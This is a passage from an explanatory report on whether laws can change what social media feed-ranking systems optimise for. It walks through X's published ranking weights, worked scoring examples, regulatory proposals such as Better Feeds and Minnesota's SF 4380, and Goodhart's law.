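# Can regulators change what recommender systems optimise for?

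## How a feed is ranked and where a rule can reach it

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to look through. Social media companies use one to build the feed, the list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens the app. Feeds once mostly showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, meaning how likely that user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, date the change to 2016 at Instagram and Twitter (now X) and to 2021 at Reddit. Their paper grew out of a workshop that brought together academics and ranking specialists from seven large platforms.

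Platforms have a strong commercial reason to rank feeds by predicted engagement. Several keep some users on a roughly chronological feed for comparison, and those users spend much less time on the service and come back less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Critics say that ranking by predicted engagement favours sensational and hostile posts. Governments have begun to write rules for feeds, including the EU's Digital Services Act.

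Some people think a law can set the goal of a ranking system much as it sets emission limits for cars. Others expect the company to retune the system so that it meets the letter of the law but behaves as before. A third group thinks the state should stay out of the choice, because deciding what a feed favours comes close to deciding what people read.

How much is at stake in regulating ranking depends on how much the order of posts matters, and it seems to matter more than users notice. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's r/popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%, though few participants named position as a reason for their choice. Position made no significant difference to how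 relevant, trustworthy or well made a post seemed. The 40% is a rough guide because participants saw screenshots, which differ greatly from a live feed.

### Gathering and predicting

X is the easiest case to follow because the company publishes much of its code. Other platforms differ in detail, but Cunningham and colleagues describe them as having the same core, often with hundreds of extra terms.

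X (2026) describes the steps in the notes to its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second component, Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked authors or contain muted words. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, estimates that a few thousand candidates go into this process. A rule that applies only to the later scoring does not change this step, and a post that the search never retrieves cannot be recommended, however well it would have scored.

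Next, a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, uses the user's history and each candidate post to estimate the probability that the user will take each of dozens of actions, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting the post, or following or muting its author. It scores each post independently of the other candidates.

These predictions are based mostly on implicit signals, which are behaviours the system treats as signs of interest although the user never stated any. Watch time and clicks are the standard examples. An explicit signal is a preference the user states, such as a chosen topic, a survey answer or a press of "not interested". Likes fall between the two. Cunningham and colleagues count them as engagement because other people can see a like and it does not directly control the feed.

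The distinction between explicit signals and behaviour is even less clear inside the ranking system. X's formula contains a term for "not interested", but for nearly every post the user hasn't pressed that button, so the model estimates how likely they are to press it, largely from their past behaviour. An explicit signal therefore usually enters the ranking as a prediction, and a law requiring platforms to "use explicit signals" would have to specify whether such predictions count.

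### The ranking score

The system then boils the probabilities down to one number per post, the ranking score:

score = (weight₁ × P(action₁)) + (weight₂ × P(action₂)) + …

People at the company choose the weights, although an engineer can instead train a model to produce the final order without hand-set weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report whose title means "Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like", lists the values X published in August. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), by an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, gives the values for early December.

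| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

A reply had a weight of 5 in August. Each second a user is predicted to spend looking at a post has a weight of 0.004. Going by the weights alone, thirty seconds of predicted viewing adds as much as a 24% chance of a like.

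The weights in the table multiply probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. When the table came out, many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report wipes out 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code to correct this. The large weight on reports mostly makes up for their rarity. Antipov gives the average probability of a report as more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like term adds 0.025 and the report term subtracts about 0.012.

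The weights also change often, and "not interested" went through five values between August and December. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, the company had already updated the file in the 2023 release once by the time of writing, and platforms often adjust such numbers. A regulator who looked at one weight alone could mistake the direction of a trend, because only the ratios between weights affect the order that the sum produces. Between August and December, X made the "not interested" penalty almost 30% larger but raised the like weight by more than 40%. The penalty therefore became weaker relative to likes: a given probability of "not interested" cancelled 86 times as much probability of a like in August and 79 times as much in December.

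Some weights depend on who is viewing the post. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X began in July 2026 to favour posts between people who follow each other. The code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts from these accounts, raising it to 20, so a post gains almost nothing if the user is unlikely to reply to it.

### After the sum

Several steps after scoring also affect the order of posts. X's code first reduces the scores of repeat authors, so the second post by the same person keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. The code can also raise one post from a small account towards fifteenth or sixteenth place, and a further step spreads similar posts apart. The system then selects 50 posts, runs a last check for spam, violence and similar content, and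 shows 35. Finally, the ad-placement software may reorder posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

These adjustments can matter as much as the weights. According to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the code Twitter published in 2023 showed that an author's subscription to Twitter Blue, the paid tier, could double a post's score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. A multiplier like this, applied after the weighted sum, could undo the effect of a rule that set every weight correctly.

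### The tests that decide what launches

Engineers propose changes to these settings all the time, and the company chooses among them with A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets the new version and another group stays on the old one. Cunningham and colleagues say such tests usually run for one or two weeks and compare clicks, impressions (the number of posts seen) and some measure of quality. Platforms also withhold changes from some users, called holdout groups, for six to twelve months to measure the combined effect of a batch of changes.

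The length of a test can reverse its result. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was above that of the holdout group. A team that judged either change on a two-week test would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its own long-term interest.

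A feed's "objective", what the system is built to maximise, can be defined at several levels. These include the training target (the actions the model learns to predict), the set of weights, and the metric used to decide which changes launch. Above these are the holdout results and the company's overall goals, such as daily users and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues separate the levels because the claim that "platforms maximise X" can be true at one level and false at another.

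### A worked example

Suppose a platform also asks some users whether a post was worth their time and trains a model to predict the answer. The platform has two posts to rank.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| P(like) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| P(reply) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| P(user says "worth my time") | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Score with weights of 1 on likes and 10 on replies | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Score after adding a weight of 1 on "worth my time" | 0.65 | 0.82 |

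Post A might be a provocation that people argue under, and post B a useful explainer. A scores twice as high as B when the ranking counts only likes and replies, but B ranks higher once the score also includes the stated judgement with a weight of 1.

The result is fragile, though. The order flips only when the new weight exceeds 0.575. At 0.5, post A still leads by 0.55 to 0.52, so the platform could fully comply with a rule that only required it to "take account of" the user's judgement and leave the order unchanged. It could also keep the new weight at 1 and raise the reply weight from 10 to 16, which would put A back in front by 0.89 to 0.88.

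The training target matters just as much. Survey answers are scarce, so the platform has to predict them for almost every post. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A weak model tends to give all posts similar predictions. If it predicted 0.40 for both posts, the new term would add the same amount to each and A would win by 0.85 to 0.62, even though the platform used the weight the law required. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" has a similar effect, because most posts meet that low standard.

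The change must also pass a test before launch. Ranking B above A reduces replies by construction, so if the platform bases its launch decision on replies per user, it will never ship the new weight.

Stated judgements can still be useful. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%, even though the survey question wasn't about whether posts were true.

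### Accuracy, deliberation and bridging as numbers

A regulator may want a feed to optimise for something other than the user's own judgement of the posts. Three alternatives come up often, and each must be expressed as a number before the ranking formula can include it. Unlike P(like), that number usually depends only on the post, so it is the same for every viewer.

Ranking for accuracy means favouring posts that are true or come from reliable sources. Nobody can check every post, so in practice ranking systems score the source, or a claim that a fact-checker has already reviewed. Facebook has used misinformation labels from outside fact-checkers, and YouTube predicts which videos are "authoritative". *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that re-ranked people's real feeds through a browser extension. One version selected posts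 by source, inserting news on topics that matched the user's interests from 95 outlets chosen with the help of outside experts' ratings. Scoring by source gives a reliable outlet's mistakes the same high score as its accurate stories, and gives no credit to an accurate post by an unknown eyewitness.

Ranking for deliberation means favouring posts that argue well, whatever their position. Each post's score comes from classifiers, which are models that rate a text for some trait. Google's Jigsaw unit offers classifiers for positive traits such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion, and for negative traits such as insult, moral outrage and attacks on identity. Stray and colleagues ranked posts by their average positive score in one version, and by that average minus the average negative score in another. Neither version measures truth, so a false post can score well if it is courteous and well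 reasoned.

Bridging means favouring posts that people on different sides of a divide both approve of. Stray and colleagues also, confusingly, use the word for their classifier scores, which depend only on a post's text. Bridging in the stricter sense requires an estimate of what share of each side would approve of a post. Suppose 80% of the left and 10% of the right would approve of one post, and 40% of each side would approve of another. Averaging the two sides' approval ranks the first post higher, by 0.45 to 0.40, but multiplying ranks the second higher, by 0.16 to 0.08. Multiplying is the simplest way to favour shared approval; Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts, uses a more elaborate formula.

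The approval figures can come from records of who engaged with what. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments that only one side engaged with. The figures can also come from a language model's guess. For the version called *Diverse Approval*, Stray and colleagues had a model judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. They sensibly limited the replacements to posts on political or social issues, because a score for shared approval would otherwise favour posts on uncontroversial subjects, such as puppies.

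The measures will often conflict. An accurate report of a scandal would score well on accuracy, but might score badly on bridging because it pleases one party and angers the other. If a legislator asks only for "quality", the company will choose between the measures.

### Where an outsider can intervene

A rule from outside can enter this process at seven points.

- Permitted inputs: the rule says which signals the system may or may not use, for instance no watch time in feeds for children.
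- The objective itself: the rule says what the score must reward, such as a minimum weight on a bridging term.
- Limits on outputs: the rule bars or caps certain results, whatever the score.
- Measured outcomes: the rule sets a target in the world, such as fewer teenagers reporting unwanted contact, and leaves the method to the company.
- User choice: the rule makes the platform offer another feed, or settings that change the ranking.
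- Risk procedures: the rule makes the company study the harm its system may do, act on the findings and keep a record.
- Disclosure: the rule makes the company publish its weights, test results or data.

Companies have already made several of these changes to their own systems, which at least shows that the changes are possible. In 2021 Facebook restricted inputs when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Limits on outputs are the easiest to write into software. X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations, and a comment above the filter quotes the law it implements.

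Rules that target outcomes are difficult to apply when the outcomes are hard to measure. One platform at the workshop found that "a narrow scope works". It can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but general well-being hardly changes in any experiment. Ranking changes usually shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most tests to detect. A target for polarisation or happiness would therefore be very hard to enforce.

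The effect of giving users a choice depends heavily on the default. Ranking controls other than the follow button attract a few percent of users at most. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of users chose to hide like counts, but when Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

X's August release disclosed more than its earlier ones. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, since the role of X's Grok model in the feed remained unclear. Mick ran into a small instance of this problem in December. By then the code included a label for posts that fish for replies,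 described as giving such posts no credit for predicted replies. The public version lacked the last of the switches that turn this rule on, so Mick could only guess that it was live.

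## The view that law can set the objective

Many of the people who think a law can set a feed's objective have spent years studying or building recommender systems. Aviv Ovadya, Luke Thorburn and the Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray belonged to the expert group behind the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), which makes detailed proposals for legislators and platforms. Amnesty International wants something similar in Europe. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) sets out Amnesty's case for binding design standards and for feeds that rely on preferences users have expressly signalled.

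The European Commission has moved some way in this direction. Under its non-binding guidelines on protecting minors, platforms should avoid implicit signals unless using them is in the child's best interests, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute explains in *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*. The institute says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its own proposals influenced the guidelines.

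Supporters of this view argue that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want and that companies already have better signals. They add that competition discourages any one company from relying on those signals, and that a regulator can require their use without writing ranking code. The evidence that better objectives exist is much stronger than the evidence that a law can make companies adopt them.

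### Behaviour as a guide to what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away. The platform in their model has no profit motive and only wants to make its users happy, but it can misread them in the same way.

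The user in the model has two selves: an impulsive self that reacts only to the post on the screen, and a reflective self that thinks ahead and whose preferences are taken to be what the user really wants. While the reflective self is still interested, each post is worth v̄ on average, and the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each post, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps scrolling with probability p at each post. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

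A session therefore contains an average of 1/(1 − q) wanted posts, followed by p/(1 − p) unwanted ones:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both numbers are zero. Suppose a wanted post is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per post.

| Version of the feed | q | p | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
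|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts that hold the user's real interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who saw only session lengths could not tell the feed worth 9 to its users from the feed worth 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its posts are, engagement peaks where users gain nothing, on net, from visiting. Any further increase in moreishness drives users away, and the paper connects this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. If more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, engagement and value rise together at first, then value falls while engagement keeps rising. The model is therefore not a case against all optimisation for engagement, and Kleinberg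 and colleagues accept it where, as with salad, people's consumption reflects what they value.

Evidence from a real feed supports the same conclusion. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse.

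*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news across seven social media platforms* reports that a given user's lower-quality news posts drew more engagement on average than the same user's better ones, even where no algorithm ranked the feed. This is a fair challenge to anyone who blames algorithms for the appeal of low-quality news. Engagement is still a poor measure of value, because people can regret what they click on even without an algorithm. But a law that pushed better news up the feed would work against what people click on.

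This part of the argument also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Most people would probably accept that assumption about the chips, but applying it to what adults read is a value judgement that no experiment can settle.

### What companies already know

The evidence that better signals exist comes largely from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe an industry workshop where many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality, especially in politics and health. Facebook's lists of its 20 most-viewed links and posts in 2021 and 2022 offer some public support. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed a basic quality check, for example because the account was anonymous or the content was copied.

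Companies have often changed the signals they use. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and began to combine them with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users came back. Watch time is still a form of engagement, so this shows only that some kinds of behaviour are better guides than others. Facebook went further in 2022, when it used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike. Users surveyed said 3.3% more often that a post was worth their time, and 4.3% more often that it led to useful political discussion. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

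Cunningham and colleagues conclude that giving quality some weight often increases long-term retention, meaning more users keep coming back. The best public evidence is two long tests at Facebook and YouTube, in which activity first moved one way and later the other. There is less evidence for surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' accounts.

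Retention is also a better guide than session length, but still not a good one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a returning user must expect to gain something. But the user returns whether the visit is worth 9 or 1, so a company could raise retention and still fail to deliver most of the possible value.

Sources differ on how widely companies use these signals. Most platforms at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, which draws on conversations with designers and product managers, calls the use of surveys in ranking "far from pervasive". Companies often run surveys to gauge general sentiment without using the answers in ranking. The institute cites Pinterest and the dating app Hinge as exceptions. Pinterest surveys users about qualities such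 as inspiration and uses the answers to judge new models before launch, and Hinge asks people how their dates went.

### Bridging and harm to other people

*Better Feeds* defines value by each user's own considered preferences. This leaves out harm to other people. For example, someone may still want a feed full of attacks on the other party after careful thought. The case for bridging starts from these effects on others.

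Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, argues that ranking may matter most because it influences what people produce. Attention can bring money and power, so a feed that rewards conflict gives politicians and journalists a reason to supply it, and those who refuse reach fewer people. Ovadya calls the result a race to the bottom. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that publishers had told Meta its incentives were leading them to publish things they weren't proud of.

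Ovadya thinks the usual alternatives leave much of this problem in place. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most, and letting users choose a ranking system does little if the available ones still reward division. Every default rewards something, so Ovadya wants the default to reward bridging. The argument depends on ranking having a real effect on division, and Ovadya acknowledges that researchers disagree about its size.

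Ovadya and Thorburn develop the idea in *Bridging Systems*. They define the goal as mutual understanding and trust across divides, and they want disagreement to continue but become more constructive. They accept that optimising more for bridging means optimising less for engagement, but leave open how much the two conflict. Thorburn and Ovadya (2023) also warn that bridging is "not a panacea", because social conflict has causes such as inequality that no algorithm can remove.

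Ovadya asks policymakers for funding, for measures of how far products divide people, and for "platform democracy", in which the people a feed affects decide what it should reward. Ovadya does not ask governments to order companies to use bridging. Platform democracy is an answer to the worry about who gets to choose what feeds reward. So far, then, bridging has had stronger advocates as a design than as a legal duty.

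### Why a company might not move alone

If better signals exist, competition may explain why companies don't already rely on them. When Facebook and Instagram tested roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company that gave up that much attention could lose users and advertising to rivals that did not. A rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage.

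A common rule might also do more good than the same change at one company. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, written by the team that ran the browser-extension experiment, predicts larger effects if a whole platform adopts new ranking, because less polarised people share less polarising material, and journalists and politicians would adapt to the new incentives. Creators who post on several platforms would presumably adapt more if all the platforms changed.

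This argument conflicts somewhat with the evidence on retention. If quality signals bring users back, a company should gain from adopting them even if its competitors don't, and it needs no law to protect it. Iyer answers that the gain can take two years to appear, and that it's hard to persuade a team to accept worse numbers until then. Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement* that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. Stray told Hendrix that companies keep their findings secret from each other, so smaller platforms may not know that quality signals bring users back. Longer tests and published results could ease these problems without any rule about the objective.

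The collective-action argument is therefore strongest for objectives that mainly benefit people other than the user, such as bridging. Even for these, it is uncertain whether adopting them would hurt a company. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X. All the evidence is indirect, because a test in today's market cannot show what would happen if every platform changed at once.

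### What *Better Feeds* would require

American state and federal lawmakers introduced more than 75 bills on the design of algorithms between 2023 and early 2025, according to *Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025). Many proposals would require chronological feeds or limit personalisation. Cooper and Arnao, both of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, think this approach misses better options. The 2020 tests give their view some support. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% in Facebook's chronological feed and by 20% in Instagram's, partly because the normal feeds already took quality into account when ranking posts.

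*Better Feeds* instead asks platforms to optimise for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match users' deliberate, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. Its core proposals leave much to the companies' discretion.

| Area | What platforms would have to do | What they would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish their input data and weights, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge ranking teams | The inputs, weights and metrics |
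| User choice | Offer at least one feed optimised for long-term value, and honour stated wishes about what to recommend or block | How to measure long-term value |
| Minors | Make such a feed the default, or use a non-personalised one if they know too little about long-term value to minors | How to measure long-term value to minors |
| Long-term tests | Keep holdout groups for at least 12 months, publish overall results and submit to an independent audit | Whether to act on the results |

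In countries where the law allows more, the expert group also recommends making the long-term feed the default for everyone. Platforms would also publish samples of their most widely seen posts and of typical sessions, and measure harm to groups at particular risk.

The demand for team metrics is probably the cleverest of these. A platform may track thousands of numbers, and outsiders would learn little about which ones matter if it published them all. They would learn far more from the targets used to judge a ranking team's performance each year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, a set of draft clauses for legislators, would require companies to publish these targets annually.

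The same draft is weaker on the ranking formula, because companies would only sort their weights into four groups by importance. X's changes between August and December 2026, which made "not interested" count for less relative to likes, might well have left every weight in the same group.

Cooper and Arnao describe the long holdouts as "a natural check against short-term thinking". If a year of updates raised clicks but made users less satisfied, the holdout group would end the year more satisfied than other users, and the published results would show it. Such tests would be new for many companies, since the institute found that most don't keep a holdout running for more than a quarter. They would also be hard for small services to run, because they have few users to put in a holdout group.

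A holdout compares this year's feed with last year's, so it can show that the feed has got worse but not that its objective was poor to begin with. The differences may also be too small to detect. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after a major change to its ranking and found no difference in well-being between users with the new feed and a six-month holdout group.

### From proposal to statute

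The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), a bill modelled on the institute's proposals, would have gone further than the core version by setting an objective for every user's default feed. A platform that ranks with personal data would have to configure the feed "to maximize one or more long-term user value metrics", but the state would not have to change the ranking formula itself. Users could claim at least $5,000 each per violation, and the attorney general could also enforce the law.

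The difficulty is that the bill defines "metrics" as whatever metrics the company uses to measure long-term user value. These must be based on what users say or on predictions from surveys, but the company writes the questions. Participants in the industry workshop found that answers depend heavily on wording, so a company could write a question that almost any popular post would pass.

"Maximize" is also ambiguous. A ranking formula with several goals needs weights to trade them off, and the bill sets none. On a strict reading, the company could rank posts only for its chosen metrics. On a loose reading, it might comply by adding a survey term with a small weight to its existing formula, like the weight of 0.5 that left the order of posts unchanged in the earlier worked example.

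The institute's draft clauses leave another gap. They would let a feed run on "high-value data", which includes predictions of what users would say. Companies can make these predictions from clicks and watch time, so they could still use the behaviour that the law was meant to demote as evidence of what users want. An outsider would need the company's data to judge how good the predictions were.

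The weakest assumption in the case for setting objectives by law is that a legislature can define a measure that stays informative when the company chooses the details and faces large penalties for missing the target. Supporters have not shown this, though they have shown that surveys and quality scores contain information that clicks lack.

Dittmer proposes shifting the burden of proof to companies. She argues that under the DSA, regulators have to work from companies' own risk reports and prove a breach without clear enough standards. She wants binding standards set first, and companies required to prove with specific evidence that they meet them. Amnesty's dispute with TikTok suggests why. Its researchers found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings, pointing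 to its safety measures. Dittmer's approach would make it harder for a company to rely on general assurances, but somebody would still have to write a standard for what the feed should optimise for.

In 2026, the full model bill appeared in the Illinois Senate and parts of it in the Alabama House, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI's Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. Minnesota lawmakers introduced the bill in both chambers later that year, but passed a child-safety law instead. That law requires large social media platforms to estimate users' ages and applies special rules to those under 16, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Chapter 111* (2026). It covers features such as personalised content, push notifications and autoplay, but sets no objective for the feed. The House approved it by 132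 votes to 2 and the Senate by 66 to 0, Minnesota Reformer reported in *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for MN children* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027.

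## The view that the optimiser will absorb the rule

A company that has to meet a legal standard for its feed will look for the cheapest way to do so, and critics of mandated objectives expect this to leave the feed much as it was. They expect the company to add the required term to its ranking formula, adjust the other terms to compensate, and continue showing the posts that keep people on the app.

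This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose engineers add a mandatory quality term and engagement drops. They then carry on as before, testing changes and launching the ones that raise engagement. Some of these changes will work by weakening the new term's effect, and the team may never find out why they worked. After a year, the feed could be back to what it was before the term was added.

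### Goodhart's law

The general form of this worry goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI, quotes his remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could affect a rule for feeds.

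- Regressional: the measure contains errors, so picking the highest scores also picks the most flattering errors. With a correlation of 0.2, like the one between predicted and actual survey answers at one platform, a post predicted to be two standard deviations better than average would turn out only about 0.4 better.
- Extremal: a pattern that holds for ordinary posts breaks down at the extremes. A post with ten comments may have started a better conversation than a post with none, but a post with ten thousand comments may well be a fight.
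- Causal: the measure and the goal go together, but raising one does nothing for the other. Close friends comment on each other's posts, yet showing people posts that attract comments doesn't make them close friends.
- Adversarial: people who gain from a high score work to raise it. Publishers can write for the formula, and a company can tune its system to the regulator's test.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the harm from optimising a measure depends on how its errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal itself, then among the top scorers a higher score tends to mean a worse item. Feeds select from the top scorers, since they show a few dozen posts out of thousands. Finding out whether a real quality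 score has errors of the harmful kind requires data, most of which the companies hold.

### Rewarding the measurable part of a job

Even an accurate measure can do damage if it covers only part of what matters. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model of an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. In the usual example, a bonus for test scores draws a teacher's time away from encouraging curiosity, which is harder to measure.

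In a simple case, where the employer measures one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is:

best bonus = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount displaced)

The "amount displaced" is how much unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose a unit of measured work is worth 1, a unit of unmeasured work is worth 2, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work. The best bonus is then 1 − (2 × 0.5) = 0, so the school should pay a flat salary and rely on the teacher's own wish to do the job well.

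A regulator is in a similar position to the school. It can score something countable, such as the share of news posts from well-rated outlets, and back the score with large fines. Engineers will work on that score, perhaps at the expense of problems that nobody counts, such as harassment in a language few of the staff speak. But a teacher may care about curiosity without a bonus, whereas a company that sells advertising has its own reason to put spare effort into engagement. Leaving the company alone is therefore a worse option for the regulator than paying a flat salary is for the school.

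Holmström and Milgrom also suggest getting around the measurement problem by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. An employer who can't tell how hard someone works can still forbid a second job during office hours. For feeds, the equivalent would be a ban on certain signals.

### What the company knows

The company also knows far more than the regulator about how accurate its predictions are, what past experiments found and how users respond to small changes. Suppose twenty versions of a feed would all satisfy the law, but would reduce time spent by different amounts, from nothing to 10%. The company can test all twenty and launch the one that reduces time spent the least. The regulator sees only the version that launched and can't easily tell whether another would have served the law's purpose better.

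Even a published weight is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what unit it applies to. X gives each second of predicted viewing a weight of 0.004. If it measured viewing in minutes instead and changed the weight to 0.24, the ranking of posts would stay the same.

### A 30% rule

Suppose a law requires quality to have a weight of 30% in the ranking score, leaving 70% for engagement. A company has two posts to rank.

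| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Quality | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Score: 0.7 × engagement + 0.3 × quality | 0.69 | 0.705 |
| Same weights, engagement scale multiplied by ten | 6.36 | 4.485 |
| Same weights, both measures in standard deviations | 0.76 | 0.82 |

B wins narrowly under the rule. The company then multiplies its engagement scale by ten, so that A's engagement becomes 9 and B's becomes 6. The weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, as the law requires, but A now wins easily. On the original scale, quality's share of the total weight has fallen from 30% to about 4%. Any increase above about 7% would have put A in front.

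The law could close this gap by requiring the company to express each measure in standard deviations from its average, across all the posts eligible for that user's feed, before applying the weights. The last row of the table shows the result for a pool of posts in which both measures average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.25. Multiplying engagement by ten now has no effect, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold. The calculation would be feasible. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's code already contains a mode, switched off, that scores each post against the average of its batch.

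Other gaps would remain. The company could give A's author a 10% bonus after the sum, which would lift A to 0.836. It could also add very poor posts to the candidate pool. If these raised the standard deviation of quality from 0.25 to 0.27, differences in quality would count for less and A would win by 0.787 to 0.78. A rule that covered the final order and the choice of candidates could close both gaps.

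The definition of quality is a bigger problem. If the company's model rated A's quality at 0.3 instead of 0.2, A would win by 0.88 to 0.82. An error that small could easily be an honest mistake, and no rule about arithmetic would catch it. Someone outside the company would have to decide what quality means and check the ratings against real posts.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

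In 2018 Facebook gave its feed a new objective, which it said was for the good of its users. The change shows what happened when people with full access to the data and code tried to express a social aim as a number, though it isn't a case of evasion, because no law required it.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reconstructed the episode from internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that product managers should now aim for more contact between friends and relatives, where before they had tried to show each user relevant posts. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

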